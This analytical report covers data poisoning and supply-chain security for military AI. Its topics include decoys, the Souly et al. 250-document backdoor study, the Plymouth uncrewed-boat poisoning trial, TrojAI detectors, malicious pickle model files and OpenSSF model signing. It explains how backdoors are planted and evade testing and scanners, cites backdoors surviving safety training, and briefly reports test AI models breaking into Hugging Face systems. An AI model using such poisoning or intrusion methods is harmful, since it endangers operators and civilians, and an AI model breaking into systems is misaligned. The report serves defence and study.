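Collection is the hardest of these to protect, because the enemy controls what appears in the images. ExecutiveGov, drawing on an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the example of an adversary altering how its vehicles look in images used to train a target recogniser. Russia decides what its attack drones look like and already flies cheap decoys among them, and a navy that lays mines can also lay objects that resemble mines.

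A decoy that the labeller recognises may improve the model, because it gives the developers a labelled example of a decoy. The Navy seems better placed than a drone unit to get the label right, because mine-clearance teams eventually have to deal with each suspicious object and can then report what it was. Wreckage can show what an intercepted drone was, but nobody may ever go back to check a vehicle that appeared for a few seconds between trees.

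A model can learn a false shortcut even from correctly labelled footage. Suppose every enemy drone in a season's footage has the same dark paint. The model may learn to rely on the paint, and the enemy could then make it less accurate by repainting the drones, perhaps without knowing that the model exists. The TrojAI researchers call such shortcuts natural trojans. Ukraine's mix of cameras partly protects against this one, since thermal cameras are far less sensitive to colour.

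Staff at labelling contractors see large amounts of material and often do repetitive work for modest pay. An adversary who recruits one labeller needs no technical skill, although the labeller can do less damage if someone else reviews the work.

### The Chinese ship

Developers add outside data because more data usually helps. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that this gives armed forces a reason to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public material, and that a system becomes more exposed as it takes in more data. The article's example, an incident in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship, is easy to mistake for an attack.

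*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, first reported the incident. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, which came from US Special Operations Command Pacific. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air.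 The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts how officials then examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

This was an error, and nobody has reported that China, Iran or anyone else planted false information. It also didn't involve a weapon's model or its training data, because the chatbot read the sources while it was answering. Like the two data systems, the chatbot combined material of very different reliability into a single confident answer.

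The many articles about the incident make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was bound, though the Homeland Security Newswire article says the components were going to Iran. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports. Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter relies on the public reporting. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

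It is also unclear why the chatbot got the cargo wrong. It may have drawn on a bad source, or it may have invented the conclusion (a hallucination). Better checks on incoming data would help only with a bad source. Requiring every claim to link to its source document would help in both cases, because a reader checking the claim would find either a weak document or none.

### Fast retraining and the time to check

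Officials stopped the boarding because someone took a second look while there was still time. Fast retraining leaves less time for such checks. A three-day check of new sonar recordings would take up less than 2 percent of a six-month update but half of a six-day one. A project manager under pressure to finish in six days will be tempted to shorten the check.

Slow updates also carry risks. A week of checks would roughly double the time that Zvook, the Ukrainian acoustic network, needs to prepare for a new type of drone. For most of the war, Ukrainian developers have probably been right to treat an outdated model as the greater danger, because drones change constantly and nobody has publicly documented a poisoning attack.

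Faster retraining also helps the Navy recover from poisoned data, provided the team knows which data to remove. The team has to remove that data and train the model again. If that takes six days, the fleet can soon have a clean model. Under the old schedule, the Navy might have had to choose between a suspect model and none for half a year.

The right balance between speed and checking will differ between the two systems. A navy can survey a stretch of seabed before a crisis, take its time checking the recordings, and reserve the six-day update process for new types of mine. Ukraine has less choice about timing, but it can check some data more than others. It could train at once on data from a new drone's wreckage that specialists have examined, and hold back unexplained clips from unfamiliar sources.

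### Checks on incoming data

The most basic safeguard is to record which unit and sensor produced each item, when and where, who labelled it and any later changes. ExecutiveGov notes that official US guidance from 2025 recommends such provenance checks during collection, along with quality control. The record has to be digitally signed and stay with the image. Even a perfect record would not expose a decoy, because it would correctly show that a drone had filmed a physical object at that place.

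Separating duties limits the damage one person can do. The person who labels a batch should not be able to approve it, and the engineers who train a model should not choose the images used to test it. This matters in the Dataroom, where companies can train and validate their own models on the same platform. Even an honest company could get a misleading score if its training and test images contain the same error.

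Duplicate labelling means giving the same image to two people who cannot see each other's answers. If each mislabels 2 percent of images, and their mistakes are independent, both will get the same image wrong only about once in 2,500. This works well against carelessness and against a single corrupt labeller, but badly against a good decoy, because whatever fools one person is likely to fool the other. A third reviewer with different information, such as a thermal image or a report from the ground, would help more than another reviewer looking at the same image.

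Labelling everything twice is expensive, so a ministry may prefer to recheck a random sample. If a contractor's employee has falsified 1 percent of the labels in a large batch, a reviewer who rechecks 300 images has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. If the employee falsified only 0.1 percent, the chance of finding one drops to about 26 percent. Sampling is therefore a good defence against clumsy or large-scale tampering, but it is likely to miss small amounts, which some experiments suggest can be enough for an attack to work. The reviewer also has to tell a falsified label from an honest mistake, which is rarely possible from a single wrong label.

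Quarantine keeps new data out of the main training set until these checks are complete. Meanwhile, developers can train one version of the model with the new batch and one without, and compare them. If the new batch makes the model worse at recognising something the batch doesn't contain, somebody should inspect the batch by hand. The comparison takes more computing but little staff time, so it may fit into a six-day cycle. Limiting how much data any one source can contribute would also help, particularly where an enemy can stage the same scene many times in one area.

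The comparison needs a fixed, trusted test set, which developers never use for training and few people can change. The defender should build it as far as possible from objects under its own control, such as captured drones flown on a test range or practice mines laid by its own divers. A fixed set can reveal a slow decline that a comparison with last week's data would hide. The testers should report results for each type of target. If 20 of 2,000 images show a particular mine, a model that starts missing all 20 loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

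A fixed test set goes out of date, however, and a model that scores perfectly on last year's drones may fail on this year's. Developers can keep the old set and add a second one for new threats, with the same restrictions on who can change it. The second set will always be less reliable, because its images are recent, few and often from places where the enemy chose what the camera would see.

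## Experiments in poisoning training data

A trusted test set can show that poisoned data has made a model worse, but an attacker who plants a backdoor tries to leave the test score unchanged. Researchers have planted such backdoors in many experiments, mostly on models unrelated to weapons. One of the published cases closest to military use is a 2023 trial on a small uncrewed boat.

### What the attacker wants

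Researchers describe a backdoor with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that cause the error the attacker chose. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, defines attack success rate this way for models that classify images.

Call the model trained on untouched data M, and the model trained on poisoned data M*. The attacker wants to change the training data so that:

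- clean accuracy of M* ≥ clean accuracy of M − ε, where ε is a drop too small for a tester to notice
- the attack success rate of M* is as high as possible.

Suppose M identifies 9,200 of 10,000 ordinary images correctly and M* identifies 9,190. The developer sees the score slip from 92.0 to 91.9 percent, which could easily be chance. Now someone adds the trigger to 500 images of armoured vehicles, and M* misses 480 of them. The attack success rate is 96 percent. (M would miss a few of the same 500 images too, so a careful experimenter reports both figures.)

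A target recogniser can go wrong in more ways than a model that only names what is in a picture. *ODPure* (2026), which proposes a way to clean such models, lists three errors: mislabelling an object, missing it, or reporting one that isn't there. On a battlefield, missing an object would hide the attacker's vehicles, and reporting a nonexistent one might waste the defender's ammunition. Mislabelling could be the worst error if the model took a civilian vehicle for a military one. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a single backdoor can cause all three errors across a whole scene.

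### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Testing can reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs include its trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one input in 100,000, and a tester picks 10,000 inputs at random. Each input has a 0.99999 probability of not containing the trigger, so the probability that none of them contains it is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90 percent.

The tester would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one trigger. Even then, the tester might miss the attack, because a recogniser with 92 percent accuracy makes about 24,000 mistakes on 300,000 images, and the three or so images containing the trigger would not noticeably change that total.

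The assumed rate of one in 100,000 is also generous, because an attacker who chooses a marking for its own vehicles can keep it hidden until it is needed. Until then, the trigger never appears in ordinary footage, so testing on more of that footage makes no difference. According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoored model can also have a low error rate even on its own corrupted training data.

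### BadNets and the poisoning of web data

The stop-sign experiment described earlier comes from BadNets, a 2017 paper that Reese and colleagues credit as the first to put backdoors in image classifiers. They add that the backdoors could survive transfer learning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a new task. A later attack, BadEncoder, targeted the large image models that developers use as a starting point, and a single backdoor in the starting model carried over to several models built on it.

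Ukrainian developers who start from open-source vision models could end up with a backdoor in the finished recogniser even if their own footage is clean. Nobody has reported finding such a backdoor.

BadNets did not address how an outsider would get bad data into someone else's training set. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did so in their 2023 paper *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Some large datasets are spread over many websites, and developers download the contents when they need them. Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors, explained at the Black Hat conference that some of these web domains expire and go up for sale. Whoever buys one controls what developers download from it. Carlini's team estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of either of two large image datasets for about $60.

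The team also argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. That would amount to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training set for language models.

These estimates describe what an attacker could do to public data. Combat footage does not come from expired websites, so the risk to a weapon lies mainly in the public images and ready-made models that developers use alongside it. Recording a hash of each image when the dataset is compiled would let developers detect later substitutions, but not images that were already poisoned.

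### The 250 documents

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that the percentage hardly mattered. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text.

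The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. It also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They considered an increase of 50 after the trigger a noticeable failure of the model. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size showed increases of more than 200 by the end of training.

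For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments. It trained an existing model to switch from English to German when given a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In another, it gave a finished model extra training on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

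The models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger but did not match it. A tester who tries to set off a backdoor by guessing the trigger may therefore come close and still see no sign of it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that makes a language model helpful and safe, so they do not claim to have shown a complete attack. They studied a narrow set of behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more data. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

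The figure of 250 cannot be assumed to hold for a weapon. A target recogniser learns from labelled images, and planting a backdoor in one could take far fewer or far more poisoned examples. But if their number matters more than their percentage there too, collecting more footage will not weaken the attack. In a collection of five million frames, 250 would be 0.005 percent, and a reviewer who rechecked 300 frames at random would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of finding one.

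### Object detectors, aerial images and radar

An object detector has to locate each object as well as name it. *DETOUR* (2026), which presents a new backdoor attack on detectors, notes that researchers have studied such backdoors less than those in simpler image models because detection is more complex. Backdoors in detectors can work in the laboratory. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) reports one that lets the attacker choose among many targets after the model is in use, with a high success rate and little effect on performance on clean images.

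The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes an early attack on models that label every pixel of an image. The attack had a low success rate and produced results that did not fit the rest of the scene.

Aerial and radar images are closer to what many weapons use, but much of the work on them concerns misleading a model that has already been trained rather than poisoning its training data. For example, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) studies patches that mislead a trained model, and *SRAW-Attack* (2026) distorts radar images for the same purpose.

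One finding in the radar paper bears on training. Its researchers mapped which parts of an image a recogniser used and found that it relied more on the background than on the target. If all the images of one vehicle come from the same test range, a model that relies on the background may partly be recognising the range.

### The boat at Plymouth

Researchers at the University of Plymouth tested a poisoned detector at sea. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) examined the software of Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the university operates as an experimental platform for the Royal Navy. Bauza carries sensors to support anti-submarine warfare, but the paper describes no weapon on it.

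An operator normally controls the boat over a satellite link. If the link fails, a vision model takes over. The boat then continues its mission unless the model detects an object ahead, such as another vessel, in which case the boat stops and waits for the link to return. A model that misses a vessel can therefore cause a collision.

The researchers altered stored training images and labels so that the model would stop recognising a vessel when a coloured patch was visible on it. For the more dangerous trials, they used a much smaller boat running an identical model and kept manual control of the throttle. The boat behaved normally until the patch came into view. The model then failed to recognise the other vessel, and the boat ran into it.

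Conditions at sea made the results less consistent than they would have been in a laboratory. The position of the sun affected them considerably. Salt on the camera housing and drops of water weakened the attack, but they also made the model worse at recognising ordinary vessels. The paper shows that such an attack can work on a real boat, but not how often, because it gives no success rates and leaves proper measurement of these effects to later work.

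The poisoned model depended on a single camera, and there were no defences aimed at attacks on AI. Walter and colleagues recommend hashing the training data, which would have revealed the altered files, and logging who has access to it. A second kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera or, more simply, radar, could have stopped the boat even with the poisoned model on board. They also point out that an attacker who can change the test data as well as the training data can make the model appear to work.

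### Filtering the training data

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. Controls at the point where data enters can catch some of them, but automatic filtering is harder because poisoned examples can look normal. Reese and colleagues describe the Poison Frogs experiment, in which no single training image looked suspicious. They also cite a study of language models in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple tests for unusual data failed to prevent it.

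A labeller may be able to plant a backdoor without altering any images. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 experiment that did this by changing only the labels. A filter that compares each label with the contents of its image might catch such an attack, but one that only looks for strange images cannot.

TrojAI offers relatively little on filtering training data because it focused on buyers who often cannot see that data. A defence ministry that runs its own training platform has the data and should filter it.

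### Inspecting the finished model

TrojAI tested its detectors in a series of contests. The US standards institute NIST and other evaluators trained large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table compares one team's method of analysing weights with methods that try to reconstruct the trigger.

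| Contest round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Learning by trial and error in a simulated world, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same task, with a randomised world, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

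Object detection matters most here, and it was one of the hardest tasks for weight analysis. Reconstruction did much better thanks to ODSCAN, a tool for scanning detectors built by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. Older scanners took about 50 hours to examine one of these models, while the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN picks out the pairs of objects that an attacker is most likely to have linked, then searches only for triggers that would make the detector label one as the other. This cut the time to a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, about half of them backdoored, its accuracy averaged 94 percent, compared with 61 percent for scanners adapted from simpler image models.

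Accuracy of 94 percent is less reassuring when backdoors are rare, because most alarms will be false. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector is right 94 percent of the time on models with and without backdoors. Among 1,000 models, it will probably catch the one with the backdoor, but it will also flag about 60 clean ones. On average, only about one alarm in 65 would be real. A ministry would need a second, slower examination for every model the detector flagged.

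*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that ODSCAN fails when the attack does not tie one particular kind of object to another. It also notes that a rival method works only on detectors that first propose regions of the image and then classify them. That method therefore does not work on YOLO models, including the Plymouth model.

The contest scores probably overstate somewhat how well the detectors would work in practice. Teams could submit repeatedly and tune their tools to each round, while a real defender has one suspect model and no scores to tune against. Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors were very sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models.

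If a developer has adapted a public model, a defender who holds the original file can see exactly how the weights changed. Most of the contest teams could not make this comparison, but the TrojAI evaluators found that it made detection much easier. A firm that starts from an open-source recogniser should therefore keep an untouched copy, although the comparison will not help if the original was already poisoned.

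Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. In 40 of the language models, researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers to detect whether a backdoor was active, with an average AUC of 0.935. But they had to know the trigger in advance to train it, so the method is more useful for studying backdoors than for finding them.

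Even a detector that finds the trigger may produce an image people can't interpret. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed triggers from a backdoored image model, and 100 people tried to identify them from eight options. With one entry, 92 percent recognised a clownfish, but only 5 percent recognised a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. An officer warning drone crews about a marking would need a reconstruction as recognisable as the clownfish.

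### Removing a backdoor

If a model is expensive to replace, its owner may want to repair it. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95 to 19 percent, it removes 80 percent of the attack's success. If the model's accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent, it keeps 90 percent of its original accuracy. Fidelity is the product of these two fractions, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

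In a round on image classifiers, pruning, which deletes weights that seem suspicious or unnecessary, scored only 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51 percent. A method from the research institute SRI did far better. It adds a second network that monitors the model's activations and corrects them when an input seems to contain a trigger. TrojAI's final report gives the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, and clean models kept an accuracy of 98 percent.

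SRI trained the second network on examples from 288 models, half of them with known backdoors, and a drone maker is unlikely to have such examples. The method also needs reference images. When the images came from a different kind of scene, triggers worked 29 percent of the time instead of 18 percent, and clean accuracy fell from about 97 to 90 percent. Language models were harder to repair, and the best entry on one leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52.

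Retraining on trusted data is simpler, but the results are mixed. In one set of tests on language models, researchers reconstructed the trigger and then trained the model to ignore it, which cut the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. A method called selective amnesia does not need the trigger. It trains the model on random labels until the model loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of trusted examples.

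Other backdoors have resisted retraining. BadNets showed that a backdoor could persist when a network was retrained for a new task, and Sleeper Agents later showed that backdoors in language models could survive standard safety training. Training the models on deliberately difficult inputs sometimes made matters worse by teaching them to recognise their triggers more precisely.

A small target recogniser takes much less compute to train than a large language model, so removing the poisoned images and retraining it from scratch may be easier than trying to repair it.

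### Comparing separately trained models

A defender can also train two models separately and look for cases where they disagree. If only one has a backdoor, a trigger should make it miss a vehicle that the other finds. TrojAI teams tried a related method on a single suspect model, training several "student" models to imitate it and measuring how far the students differed from the original. A backdoored original tended to differ from its students in ways that a clean one did not. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful methods for defenders who have little data, but they give no score for it in their conclusions.

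The comparison works only if the two models are separate. If two firms train on the same footage, their models will learn the same backdoor, and this may also happen if both firms start from the same open-source model. A ministry could require different starting models and give each firm a different part of the footage, though each model would then have less training data.

A backdoor also makes the two models disagree only when its trigger is present. Running both models on recorded footage in a data centre would find the backdoor after the enemy has used it, which could still save later missions. Running both on the drone would warn the pilot in time, but it needs a better chip, and the models will often disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The extra computer seems affordable on a boat the size of Bauza but may not be on a cheap attack drone.

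### How realistic are the experiments?

Laboratory attackers can choose the training data, know how the developer will use it and start again if the attack fails. Real attackers usually lack these advantages. Smith and Ingram argue that academic attacks on AI are often far removed from operations and may fail in the real world. Part of their criticism concerns attacks that need detailed calculations on the model itself. This applies less to data poisoning, because an attacker can change labels without knowing the model's weights.

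The objection is still strong. The Plymouth team had the owner's permission, and its tool relied on the training data being in a common format and in one place. TrojAI's evaluators controlled every step of training, and some of their models still had triggers that worked too rarely to use in the main contest. In the 2024 competition, triggers made by adding a patch to the image worked at least 92 percent of the time, while triggers that were ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, worked about 18 to 43 percent of the time.

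A poisoning attack on a battlefield drone would face all of these problems together. The poisoned images would have to get past the labellers and stay in the training set. The backdoor would then have to survive compression for the drone's chip and work through a poor camera, in bad light and from an unexpected angle. Each step may be possible, but no public experiment has combined them on an AI-enabled weapon. For now, an adversary who can break into a drone maker's network would probably get faster and more reliable results by attacking the drone's ordinary software.

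Some conditions favour the real attacker, however. A laboratory attacker has to find a way to get images into the dataset, whereas an army's vehicles appear in its enemy's footage anyway. An army can also wait for years and accept a low success rate. A marking that saved only one vehicle in five might still be well worth using.

The attacker's greatest difficulty may be finding out whether the backdoor worked. A researcher can test the finished model in minutes, but a commander without access to the enemy's recognition model would have to expose a crew to its cameras to find out. Capturing a drone and testing its model would largely solve this problem, so the encryption that Ukrainian firms use to protect their software from copying may also make a backdoor harder to rely on.

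## Signed model files and what a signature proves

Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them, so a file can be dangerous even if its weights are sound. Weapon developers who start from downloaded models face this risk. An attacker who took control of a developer's computer in this way could change the training data or the weights before anyone signed the finished model, and the attacker's version would then have a valid signature.

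### File formats that can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a tool that comes with the Python programming language. PyTorch uses pickle to store its files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that passes commands to the operating system.

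Hugging Face released a safer format, SafeTensors, in September 2022. It holds only the weights, so the file cannot call a function. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated 15 common formats by whether an attacker could hide working code in them. The table lists the main formats.

| Format | Can loading the file run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives, such as joblib and dill | Yes |
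| TensorFlow SavedModel, Keras HDF5 | In some circumstances |
| ONNX, GGUF | No known way |
| NumPy arrays | No, according to the 2024 rating |
| SafeTensors | No |

Some of these ratings look too generous. Kellas and colleagues write that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in particular settings, though nobody has seen this happen. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face. A NumPy file can contain pickled objects, so it is harmless only if the program that opens it refuses to load them. Safety therefore depends on the loading program's settings as well as the file format. Smith and Ingram describe a similar problem in Keras, a library for building models, which added a "safe mode" but still loads files from older versions without it.

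Developers have been slow to give up pickle. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 21 percent offered no other format. Many of the rest keep a pickle copy beside the SafeTensors one for older programs, and a user who loads the pickle copy gets no benefit from the safer format.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, which lets pickle files call only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent contained a model the loader would reject. Some library maintainers have turned the loader off so that their users' models will load. The team's own tool analyses each library's source code to build a separate list of permitted functions. In a test, it blocked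 all 84 malicious models but also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones, which would probably tempt busy developers to turn it off too.

A drone maker chooses which model files to accept, so it could require SafeTensors for every model that enters its network. If it needs an older model, an engineer can load it once on an isolated computer, save the weights in SafeTensors and discard the original. This removes any code hidden in the file, but not a backdoor in the weights.

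A model repository can be unsafe even when its weights are safe. Models with unusual designs often come with Python scripts that describe how the weights fit together, and users can let these scripts run when the model loads. Choosing the SafeTensors file gives a developer very little protection if they then allow the script beside it to run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined about 45,000 repositories with custom scripts like these on five model-sharing platforms.

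### Malicious models in public repositories

Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some of the code gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and some stole passwords from the browser.

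Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that users uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face. That is about one in 2,600, three times the earlier rate. But the two teams used different tools, so the figures do not show that attacks have become more common.

The paper describes only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Many of the others may be tests by security researchers, who also upload such files to see whether scanners detect them. One of the two was presented as a language model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so comparing the file's size with its description would have exposed it. It opened a connection that let the attacker control the user's computer, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before the team found it.

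Four existing scanners caught 29, 56, 80 and 93 percent of the 41 malicious models. They search files for the names of dangerous functions, so they miss functions that are not on their lists and files they cannot unpack. Ali and Case's tool instead runs the model in a controlled environment and monitors what it does to the computer. The comparison favors their tool because it had found all 41 models. In a subset of 10,000 models, where the team also inspected everything the other scanners flagged, the new tool caught five of the eight malicious models.

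False alarms are the bigger nuisance in practice. The older scanners together flagged 565 models in that subset, and 557 of those were false alarms. This is a reason to be wary of the largest published totals. For example, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The company sells scanning software, and an issue may be just a function that harmless models also use.

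Public warnings do not stop people from using flagged models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 models from Protect AI's public database and found 3,757 of them (22.1 percent) in at least one project. One sentiment-classification model had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories, and other developers had trained 24 more models from it. These figures measure exposure rather than attacks, because a flagged model may have a weakness but no hostile content.

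None of these studies found a malicious model in a weapon. The aircraft usually runs a converted copy of the model on a small chip, so pickle files mainly endanger the computers where developers train and package the model.

### How model signing works

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Users had to take the company's word for this unless a model's publisher had signed the files, because a publisher's signature lets users check the files for tampering without trusting the site that stores them.

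The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for such signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. In outline:

1. The developer's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model, including its configuration and supporting code.
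2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
3. The developer signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's computer checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it has received and compares the results with the list.

The fourth step has to come before loading. A pickle file runs its code during loading, so a check afterwards would be too late.

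Signing a single manifest that lists every file's hash is safer than signing each file separately. Suppose a recogniser's weights produce a number for each object, and a configuration file translates 0 into "tank" and 1 into "ambulance". An older release used the opposite order. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the new weights with the old configuration, and both signatures would be valid. The drone would then label ambulances as tanks. With a signed manifest, the check would fail because the old configuration's hash would not match the one listed.

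The recipient also has to look for files that are not on the list. IBM, which signs some of its models in this format, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files before they verify the signature.

### An example with three files

In this example, a target recogniser consists of weights, a list of labels and a script that prepares each video frame. The hashes below are invented and shortened to six characters.

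| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after someone changes one weight |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e40 | b95d2f |
| labels.json | 03fa6b | 03fa6b |
| prepare.py | e8d217 | e8d217 |

Suppose an intruder on the delivery server changes a single weight in the model file from 0.412 to 0.413. The drone's computer hashes the file, gets b95d2f instead of the 7c1e40 listed in the manifest, and refuses to install the model. The intruder could also change the hash in the manifest to b95d2f, but then the developer's signature on the manifest would no longer match.

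Now suppose the attacker adds 250 poisoned images to the training set a month earlier and never touches the server. Training produces different weights, with the hash 52d90c. The signing tool writes 52d90c into the manifest and the developer signs it. The drone computes the same hash, so every check succeeds and it installs the model. The hash differs from that of a model trained on clean data, but nobody has that model to compare it with, and a developer cannot know in advance what weights the training should produce.

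Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, chooses it for an application, or uses it to train another model. Google writes that each user can then trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", which is a large assumption for a weapon.

Compression creates a smaller problem of the same kind, because rounding the weights to fit a drone's chip changes almost all of them and the original signature no longer applies. Whoever compresses the model has to verify the original before compressing it, then sign the result. If nobody records the link between the two files, a valid signature on the compressed model does not show which full-size model it came from.

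### The organisation's own key or Sigstore

The OpenSSF format does not prescribe who issues the keys, so an organisation can use its own, alone or with a certificate from its internal certificate authority. It keeps the private key, preferably in a hardware module that signs models without ever releasing the key, and installs the public key on every drone. None of this needs a network connection. The main risk is that someone steals the private key or gains the use of it. They can then sign malicious models for as long as the drones accept the key, and the owner may never find out.

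Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, lets developers sign without keeping a long-term secret key. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as a work email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new key to that account. The developer signs the model and discards the key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a check in which the recipient specifies the account and login provider it expects, and verification fails if either is different.

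An attacker can still take over the developer's account. Any signature made with it will appear in the log, but this gives protection only if someone reads the log. The documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements the OpenSSF format, advises signers to watch the log for their own identity.

Public Sigstore does not suit a classified or disconnected network. Signing requires an internet connection, and outsiders could see in the log which account had signed something and when. The log would not contain the model, but an enemy who knew which account belonged to a drone team could see how often the team released updates, and perhaps notice a burst of them before an operation.

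A classified network can run a private copy of Sigstore instead. Staff would have to maintain and protect the login service, the certificate service and the log. This might be worthwhile for a ministry that handles models from many companies, as Ukraine's does. For a single drone maker, keeping its own key in a hardware module is simpler and probably safer, provided that two people must approve each signature and someone else reviews the module's records. The drone can verify either kind of signature offline if it already holds the right public keys. A valid signature does not show that the signed version is still current, which is harder to check on a device that is rarely connected.

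### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026 several large companies had adopted model signing, at least for publishing. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF writes that the format is also part of Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, but describes the feature as a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published guidance for producers and consumers of models, with maturity levels to work towards. None of these technology companies and model-sharing sites has announced signing a weapon's model.

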